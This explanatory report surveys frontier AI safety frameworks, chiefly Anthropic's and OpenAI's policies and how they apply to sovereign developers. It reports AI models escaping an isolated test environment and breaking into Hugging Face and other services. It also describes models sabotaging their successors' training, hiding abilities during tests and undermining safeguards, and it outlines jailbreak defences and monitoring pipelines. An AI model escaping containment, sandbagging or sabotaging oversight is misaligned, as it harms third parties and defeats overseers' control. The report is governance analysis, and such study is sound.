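# Frontier AI safety frameworks and what they ask of sovereign model developers

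## What a frontier safety framework is and who counts as a sovereign developer

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for in its most advanced models, what protections it adds when a model has them, and when it will hold a model back. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given time. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The frameworks have different titles, such as Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework and Frontier Safety Framework, but most follow the same reasoning.

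Nine of the twelve companies are American. Elsewhere, governments and domestic companies are building sovereign models, which they present as national alternatives to the dominant foreign ones. Several of these developers have also promised to publish frameworks, and a few have.

### The reasoning, step by step

Frameworks cover a narrow range of AI risks. Biased answers or leaks of personal data usually fall under a company's other policies. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lists four features that qualify a risk for inclusion. The model must add to the danger that existing tools, such as search engines, already create. The harm could include many deaths or tens of billions of dollars in damage. There must be a credible path from the model to the harm,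 and the harm could happen too suddenly to stop or be impossible to undo.

An invented model, here called Heron, shows how a developer works through such a risk. The figures are invented as well.

Heron's developer begins with what security specialists call threat modelling, which means describing how the model could lead to severe harm. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and work backwards, or start from the model's abilities and ask how someone might misuse them. The Forum recommends doing both. The developer's analysts imagine a small group with ordinary science degrees trying to make a known biological weapon. They split the project into stages and ask biologists where such a group would fail today. The biologists say it would fail in the laboratory, because nobody in the group could work out why an experiment had gone wrong.

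From that answer, the developer identifies which capability matters and sets a capability threshold, which Heron crosses if it gives people with basic scientific training meaningful uplift towards a known biological weapon. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available tools. Real thresholds are similar. Microsoft's 2025 framework, as METR quotes it, ranks a model as "low" if it only repeats public information about such weapons, "medium" if it gives some help to an expert with a doctorate, and "high" if it gives meaningful uplift to someone with a general science education.

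The developer next tests Heron, working to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. Its testers use a copy without refusal training, connect it to search and laboratory software, and allow it many attempts. Heron answers 20% of the troubleshooting questions when asked plainly and 60% after this work. The higher figure is the relevant one because a determined misuser could make the same effort. The developer then runs an uplift trial, in which volunteers attempt a harmless procedure of similar difficulty. The procedure is completed by 10 of 50 volunteers using only a search engine and 25 of 50 using Heron. Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model.

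The threshold doesn't define "meaningful" with a number, so a committee has to decide whether a rise from 20% to 50% qualifies. Most real frameworks also leave such terms without a number, and some have become less specific over time. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, once accepted a model for release only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change, records that the company replaced that number with a qualitative criterion in June 2026.

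Heron's committee decides that the model has crossed the threshold, and the developer adds safeguards. Some safeguards apply to the model's use, namely refusal training, filters on questions and answers, and account monitoring. Others protect the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could run Heron without any filters.

The developer now judges what risk remains. It hires specialists to attack the safeguards, and they find one way through, but the attack takes days of skilled work and the monitoring system catches it. Amazon's framework describes the standard at this stage as preventing "reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors". The developer concludes that its hosted version of Heron meets that standard and releases it. It does not publish the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards. Meta's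 2025 framework likewise assessed risk separately for closed, limited and open-weight release. If no safeguard had worked, the developer would not have released Heron at all, and for the most dangerous capabilities many frameworks also call for a halt to training.

Selling Heron after it crossed a threshold did not break the developer's promise, because frameworks contain two kinds of threshold. A capability threshold triggers closer assessment and stronger protection. A residual-risk threshold governs release, and the developer applies it after the safeguards are in place. The Forum calls this arrangement "if-then", and it appeals to developers because they can put off expensive protections until a model comes close to needing them.

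Everything above depends on what the developer compares the model with. One option is a fixed baseline, such as the tools that existed in 2023, which Anthropic used for its initial assessments when the Forum wrote. The other is marginal risk, which is what the model adds to whatever is available now. Microsoft's comparison included open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A fixed baseline keeps the standard steady, but it can penalise a careful company while its rivals release similar models with weaker protection. A marginal baseline avoids that but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk and the total grows large. The choice of baseline may decide the result for a developer that trails the leaders. If Heron only matched a model already free to download, its marginal uplift would be close to nothing, but the free model's availability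 would not change Heron's uplift over 2023 tools.

### From one company's policy to the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September that year, OpenAI followed with a trial version in December, and Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024. On 21 May, around the time of a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

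The central promise was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) archives the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs and no penalties. Signatories commit to assess risks across a model's life, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how their safeguards will keep risks below those thresholds. They also commit to set out what happens if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The remaining paragraphs cover continued investment in this work, internal responsibility for it, public reporting, and explaining how, if at all, outsiders such as governments are involved.

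The commitments apply only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition matters a great deal for smaller developers, because a signatory whose best model is a year behind can fairly argue that the commitments do not yet cover anything it has built.

Seven of the first sixteen signatories were based outside the United States: Cohere in Canada, Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung Electronics in South Korea, Zhipu AI in China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined in February 2025. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. The table sorts all twenty by what they had published by the end of 2025, using METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

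| Published by December 2025 | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Cohere, G42, Naver |
| Another kind of document | IBM (summary of existing governance practices) | Samsung Electronics (framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework | Inflection AI | 01.AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

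Nine of the eleven American signatories had kept the central promise, compared with three of the nine signatories from other countries. The definition of frontier AI may explain part of the gap, but it cannot explain all of it, because Naver, G42 and Cohere could also have cited it as a reason not to publish, and they published anyway.

When Zhu collected every public version of these policies in September 2026, they still came from the same twelve signatories. The next company to publish one was from outside the Seoul group. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, released a risk policy with three tiers and an approval committee on 3 December 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). China's AI Industry Alliance has also organised Chinese companies to sign an Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitment, according to *Frontier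 AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

Companies often revise their frameworks. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven companies and counted 306 significant changes to existing commitments, of which 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The exact share is uncertain because language models did much of the classification and no second person checked it independently, but it stayed above two-thirds whichever company Zhu left out. Some of the changes affect which models a framework covers. In March 2025 Meta replaced its file without giving it a new version number and deleted the words "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered a model that equalled the frontier without passing it.

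### What the policies have in common

METR finds nine elements that recur across the twelve policies, though not every policy has all nine. Only seven include elicitation, for example.

1. Capability thresholds: the levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new protections.
2. Weight security: measures against theft of the model by increasingly skilled attackers.
3. Deployment mitigations: limits on access and on the model's behaviour that keep users from its dangerous capabilities.
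4. Conditions for halting deployment: a commitment to stop a release if the protections are not ready.
5. Conditions for halting development: the same commitment applied to training.
6. Full elicitation: testing in a way that does not underestimate the model.
7. Timing and frequency of tests: typically during training, before release and after it.
8. Accountability: oversight from inside and outside the company, for example by a board or a third party.
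9. Updates: a procedure for revising the policy as knowledge improves.

The three dangers that appear most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Many companies extend the biological category to chemical weapons. The concern with cyberattacks is that a model might automate or strengthen attacks on critical infrastructure. In automated AI research, models do the work of expert researchers and speed up the development of further models. Unlike the other two dangers, this one needs no malicious user. Developers track it because very fast progress could leave too little time to deal with the other risks.

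Beyond these three, the policies differ. Some cover models that copy themselves to other servers, large-scale manipulation, or models that deceive their developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a minority cover discrimination at scale and child sexual exploitation. The report also finds that developers differ in how often they test, how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold, and how drastically they will respond if protections fail. Some commit to deleting a model's weights, while others commit only to pausing work on it.

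### What makes a model sovereign

There is no agreed definition of a sovereign model. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) looked for one in academic papers, policy reports, industry memos and interviews, and found that the term's meaning varies by setting. The paper adopts three working criteria. First, domestic companies or institutions do most of the development, usually in line with a national AI plan or with public money. Second, the developers choose training data to reflect the country's languages, culture and values. Third, the model is presented, openly or implicitly, as a national alternative to the mostly English-centred models that dominate the world market.

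The clearest cases are two South Korean models, HyperCLOVA X from the internet company Naver and Exaone from LG. Other examples include Falcon in the United Arab Emirates, SEA-LION in Singapore and BharatGen in India. Chae and colleagues also count France's Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen, though these cases are less clear. They include Mistral because of its stated mission of European technological autonomy, and Qwen because Alibaba emphasizes Chinese-language tests.

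The criteria concern origin and purpose. A developer can meet them without training its model from scratch. Thailand's Typhoon and AI Sweden's Nordic model are both adaptations of Llama 3, which Meta built in California. The criteria also don't set any level of capability. The study includes a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters and a version of Qwen with only 7 billion. A safety assessor can therefore infer very little about how dangerous a model might be from the label "sovereign".

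### Does the standard fit?

One argument for holding sovereign developers to the same standard is that a weapon does the same harm whether or not the model that helped make it was publicly funded. The Frontier Model Forum adds that governments in different countries generally acknowledge these severe risks, while views of other AI harms may vary by culture. Many sovereign models are also open-weight. Once a developer has published the weights, it can no longer enforce filters or monitor users, so testing before release matters more for these models than for hosted ones.

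The counterargument is cost. Uplift trials need biologists and volunteers, and protecting weights from a foreign intelligence service costs about as much for a small laboratory as for a rich one. If the model is less capable than those people can already download, this spending may add very little safety. A small team might do better to spend the money on basic protections, which Chae and colleagues found sovereign projects often neglect.

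The argument from cost is a good one for models that really do trail, but a developer has to check that its model is one of them. An overall ranking is not enough, because a model can be mediocre in general and strong in one dangerous field. DeepSeek's policy addresses this by comparing each model with existing ones separately in each risk area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Such a comparison costs far less than a full uplift trial, and the if-then structure allows developers to compare every model this way and run full trials only on those that come near a threshold. METR has drafted an example, "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI", which its index *Published company policies* offers as an illustration and explicitly not as a recommendation.

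## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the oldest frontier safety framework, has gone through nine versions. The current one, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. When Anthropic last updated the policy's web page, on 2 December, it still listed version 3.4 as current, so its November decisions to delay training and releases have not led to a new version.

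The policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It uses the same if-then reasoning that Heron's developer uses. Since February 2026, its "then" commitments have been split into what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep risk low. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

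### The four thresholds

Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the threshold for novel weapons if a group with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon as deadly as COVID-19 or worse. The baseline for the novel weapons threshold is fixed as a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

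The threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings concerns models that act against their developer's intentions. It applies when a system could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, because people rely on it heavily and it has wide access to sensitive assets and some ability to act alone and covertly. Anthropic thinks this is currently most likely inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors, and expects that government systems may qualify later. A sovereign model that ministries adopt widely could therefore approach this threshold without being outstanding at science.

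The last threshold, automated research and development, covers models that can replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress could disrupt international security. Anthropic lists energy, robotics and weapons development as examples, but for now it tests only for AI research.

| Threshold | Anthropic's plan for itself | Its recommendation to all frontier developers |
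|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Keep or strengthen its AI Safety Level 3 protections | Make a strong argument that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights makes individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| Novel weapons | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses; advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats early | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with weight security near RAND's level 4 |
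| Misaligned systems | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the systems will not commit such sabotage, using measures such as code review, monitoring and tests for deception |
| Automated research | Run ambitious security projects; log and analyse all critical AI development; test alignment systematically; publish the findings with outside review | Make strong arguments that cover attackers backed by leading states, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and models with dangerous goals |

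Anthropic's plans for itself are closest to its recommendations for the industry on known weapons and misaligned systems, where it expects to meet those recommendations but does not guarantee it. They are furthest apart on security. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the security of model weights from 1 to 5, and a company at level 4 should withstand most routine operations by the world's most capable state attackers. Anthropic recommends roughly that level to the industry for novel weapons and for automated research. For itself, it promises to maintain its present level of protection and to pursue research projects that might improve it.

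In its recommendations, Anthropic asks for arguments instead of listing controls because it found fixed lists too rigid for future models. It concedes that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument and suggests that outside bodies should judge.

Cyberattack is missing, although it is one of the three dangers that frameworks most often cover. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critique of the company's August assessment, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz understands the view that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks in practice the company needs to deal with it.

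### Making a threshold testable

"Dramatically accelerate" is too vague to test, so Anthropic specifies two ways in which the automated-research threshold can be met.

One way to meet the threshold is replacement, which means that models could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost a hypothetical $1 billion a year, models that could do the same work for $5 billion would qualify.

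The other is a doubled rate of progress. AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate means squaring the yearly gain. In the policy's example, developers use 3 times as much computation each year and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the yearly gain to 18-fold would raise the rate to only about 1.3 times normal.

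Anthropic adds several conditions:

- The pace must be double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation must plausibly account for much of the increase, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

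The last condition excludes a case that came up in internal discussion. Suppose progress would have slowed to a 3-fold gain a year without AI tools, and the tools keep it at 9-fold. AI has doubled the rate, but progress has not sped up, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. The company clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

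The evidence since then shows how hard the threshold is to apply. In its August assessment, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR, which had access to the unredacted version, calculated that the company's own figures implied 1.97. In the policy's example, 1.97 would mean a 76-fold yearly gain instead of an 81-fold one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

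On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on what its current models had shown. In an assessment published a day earlier, it had found that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on expected as well as observed acceleration. Zinner defends that choice, arguing that benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof would act too late.

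However, a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. The threshold is numerical, but only people with access to Anthropic's private data can work out whether the company has reached it.

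The announcement also leaves it unclear whether a stricter duty of outside review has begun. Anthropic must give outside reviewers an almost unredacted Risk Report, its regular public assessment of its own models, whenever the public version has major redactions and covers a model that crosses this threshold. The November statement was about the company's overall pace and did not identify a model, so Anthropic could argue that this duty has not yet begun. Its plan for this threshold includes some outside review in any case.

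### The protections against weapons misuse

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for the protections it applies to models that may help with known weapons. Earlier versions of the policy defined a series of ascending levels, each with required controls. Anthropic now uses the term only for protections that already exist.

Anthropic published a plan for the ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024. They form layers, so that an attempt which gets past one may fail at the next. A suspicious question about modifying a virus would meet them in this order:

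1. Access controls determine which filters apply. The general public gets the full set, while Anthropic may loosen them for a partner, such as a safety tester, after checking that the partner is trustworthy and the purpose beneficial.
2. Real-time classifiers, which are separate AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, read the question and then the answer as the model writes it. They can stop the answer partway through.
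3. Later monitoring examines conversations more slowly. A cheap model scans them and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one, which saves money without delaying users.
4. Rapid response begins when staff learn of a new jailbreak, meaning a technique for getting round the safeguards. They retrain the classifiers against it, and may change the model's instructions until the repair is ready.

Anthropic supports the rapid-response layer with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks before misusers do. It had put the plan into practice by February 2026, when its Risk Report listed real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty among the protections for its ASL-3 models.

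ASL-3 also covers theft of the weights. The 2024 plan requires several people to authorise access, which is temporary and limited to what the task needs, and it includes fake weights as bait for intruders. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard must stop. It reasoned that large numbers of people are more likely to get unguarded access through a jailbreak that works on every question than through stolen weights. That is plausible for known weapons, where the fear is that many amateurs will get help, but less convincing for novel ones, where a single well-funded group with a stolen copy would be enough.

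The filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Fable 5, which it launched for general use in June 2026, passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Claude Opus 5. Professional biologists and drug developers therefore can't yet use Fable 5 properly, and Anthropic plans to offer them separate trusted access.

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as its hundreds of bug-bounty participants combined. It built an automated system for attacking its own safeguards and compared the results with those of bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

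If the result holds, Anthropic can test its filters continuously without waiting for outsiders to volunteer. But the criterion that internal findings be "more substantial in aggregate" doesn't specify how to weigh one serious jailbreak against many minor ones, and the company judged its own result. Outside attackers are still useful because they may try things that the builders of an automated system never thought of.

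### What the August 2026 Risk Report concluded

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The company must explain how much risk remains after its safeguards and whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated 14 August, describes the position as of 15 July.

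Anthropic rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Claude Mythos 5, which was more capable than Anthropic's general-release models, had met the threshold for known weapons but not for novel ones, according to the news site gentic.news, and Anthropic applied protections for both.

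That caution was sensible, because a "not crossed" result for novel weapons is weak evidence. Volunteers can attempt a harmless version of a known procedure, but nobody can run a realistic trial on a weapon that doesn't exist yet. gentic.news argues that because measurement is difficult, developers are biased towards concluding that a model is below the threshold, and that intermediate warning levels would correct this. Applying the protections early has a similar effect.

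A disclosure elsewhere in the document makes the "low" rating harder to accept. Over eleven months, contractors held 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models while the filters for biological weapons were off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* ranks this as the most serious item in the document, above Anthropic's decision to raise its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", which led most of the coverage. Although the figure doesn't show that any contractor sought help with a weapon, even good filters are of little use on a channel where they are off. Testing the filters, whether by machine or by bounty hunters, would not reveal that gap.

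Outside reviewers have focused on automated research, and METR reviewed how both of the year's reports covered it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, can request an outside review of a whole report. Mowshowitz points out that it had not done so in August and urges it to request one next time.

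### The February 2026 rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy required the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, released on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026).

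Anthropic's reason is a collective-action problem. The total danger depends on every developer, so if only the careful ones pause, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful companies would also lose influence and the ability to study the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore kept as firm plans only what it expects to achieve regardless of what rivals do. Along with the Risk Reports, it now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and publicly grades its progress toward them.

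It also made some promises that depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has a model past the automated-research threshold, or soon will, and clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong protections, it will match them, and delay until it can.
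- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These promises do not cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak protections. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case. It also judges for itself which situation it is in, and admits that it will often lack the information to know.

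Critics objected to the loss of the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the rewrite broke commitments that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that scores these frameworks, has long wanted firmer limits. In a 2023 open letter, it asked all laboratories to jointly pause training more powerful models, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not.

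One defence is that the old promise was never as firm as people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post supporting the change, recalls that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair answer to anyone who believed the promise was unconditional, but it doesn't explain the timing. In the policy, Anthropic describes a careful developer pausing while careless ones continue, but acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected this problem, before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and continuing.

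The collective-action argument is stronger for long pauses. A company that stopped for two years would probably lose its place at the frontier, and the world might be no safer. The argument is a much weaker reason for a company to avoid short delays or protections that would barely set it back. Anthropic accepts this for known weapons, where it promises to maintain its safeguards whatever others do. A better rewrite of the policy could have kept an unconditional promise of limited delay, such as a fixed number of weeks whenever protections were not ready, and made only longer pauses depend on rivals. The Institute's letter and Anthropic's policy agree that long pauses need coordination, but they differ on what companies should do until governments provide it.

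### The delays of November 2026

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next model, moving the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that the industry should slow down at this stage, although he still considered a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable". ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. The delay is meant to improve alignment and the security of the weights, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it.

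Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic separately paused the general release of new advanced models so that its protections could keep up. The company is also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, beyond the dozens it had already moved.

A third measure addresses automated research. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. This fits the policy's pattern of setting a stricter standard for all companies than for one acting alone.

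None of Anthropic's promises about competitors clearly required these delays. The company acted under a clause, made explicit in April, that lets it pause whenever it thinks fit. The decision surprised at least one close reader of its share prospectus. A month earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from the prospectus that, apart from admitting independent evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

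The delays weaken the case for dropping the old promise, since they show that Anthropic could withstand a pause of several weeks without an agreement. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart or more than a year ahead of Chinese ones. Investors seemed unworried, and the shares closed 15.9% higher that day. But a voluntary delay gives outsiders less assurance than a promised one, because the company can end it at any time without breaking its policy.

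### What the policy asks of smaller developers

Anthropic wrote the policy for itself and for frontier developers generally, and mentions smaller companies only in a footnote. Anthropic would like third parties to decide which developers must analyse their risks, "with an effort to spare smaller AI developers from unnecessary compliance burden". Under the same footnote, a developer may cover a broad category of models with a single analysis, so a company that releases many variants of one model need not analyse each one separately.

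The footnote doesn't define "smaller". Revenue and staff numbers, though easy to check, are poor guides to which burdens are unnecessary, because a small laboratory's model can still come close to a weapons threshold.

Anthropic recommends setting the required level of security according to the strongest likely attackers outside a credible safety regime. Companies inside the regime would not have to treat each other as threats, so a country that joined could reduce what its own developer has to spend on guarding weights and what everyone else has to spend on guarding against that country.

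## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the first model rated Critical for cyberattack

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack, but OpenAI has two. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its next model, Astra, was the first of its models to reach the higher threshold, Critical. OpenAI released Astra that month, with safeguards it had developed largely over the preceding weeks.

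Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, is the policy behind these decisions. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but no new version seems to have appeared by early December. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains current practice and does not replace the framework.

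### Three dangers, two levels

OpenAI closely tracks a capability if the company can measure it and it could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Three categories qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's main list includes only risks it can measure, which leaves out some serious dangers. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons on a secondary list for research, because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. The same list includes models that copy themselves, hide their abilities during tests or undermine their safeguards. Version 2 also dropped political persuasion, which OpenAI decided did not fit its definition of severe harm.

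A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, while one at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, towards a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process for a biological threat without human involvement |
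| Cybersecurity | Removes limits on the scale of attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the search for useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher would have in 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

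Companies can set very different thresholds for the same danger. Anthropic sets its threshold for automated research at a doubling of the pace of progress, while OpenAI sets its Critical level at roughly five times the 2024 pace.

Before OpenAI releases a model rated High, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must protect the model against theft during development. For a model rated Critical, it also needs safeguards against the risk during development, even if it never plans a release. A model that can break into well-protected systems could attack OpenAI's own infrastructure while still in training. Version 2 of the framework did not describe the Critical safeguards, and it required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified them.

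Version 2 also made it easier to release a dangerous model. Before April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release any model above "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). The company used to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. It now calls that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately, so a model can keep a High or Critical rating and still be released.

### Who reviews the evidence

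OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most powerful settings, and treats the result as a lower limit on what the model can do. It starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial.

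If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could occur, match each with protections, and estimate the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The company's leadership also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which assesses the evidence, for one-year terms and can act without consulting them. A board committee can review decisions but doesn't have to review every one, and the full board can reverse them. The group's members therefore depend for their positions on the people they advise, and outsiders have to trust that the board would step in.

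According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, whose staff support this process, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

One clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, which is a weak condition if the other developer has almost none. A small laboratory could trigger the clause by publishing the weights of a High model.

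### The Hugging Face incident and the rules for testing

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for their cyberattack skills escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services (Fortune, 2026). A later Fortune report (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which came before Astra, and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

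Version 2 did not clearly cover this situation. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, as GPT-5.6 Sol was, it required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", but it was unclear whether a test counted as deployment. OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-ins, so the weak point was the research environment.

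OpenAI set new rules for that environment in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. Code that a model writes must run in stronger isolation, and no single breach must give a model unauthorised access to the internet. The strictest controls apply to all work on Astra and to any other research involving cyberattack.

The company also expanded its monitoring, which works in stages:

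1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. They pass possible problems to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a problem. If the model seems to have broken a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
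4. Those teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

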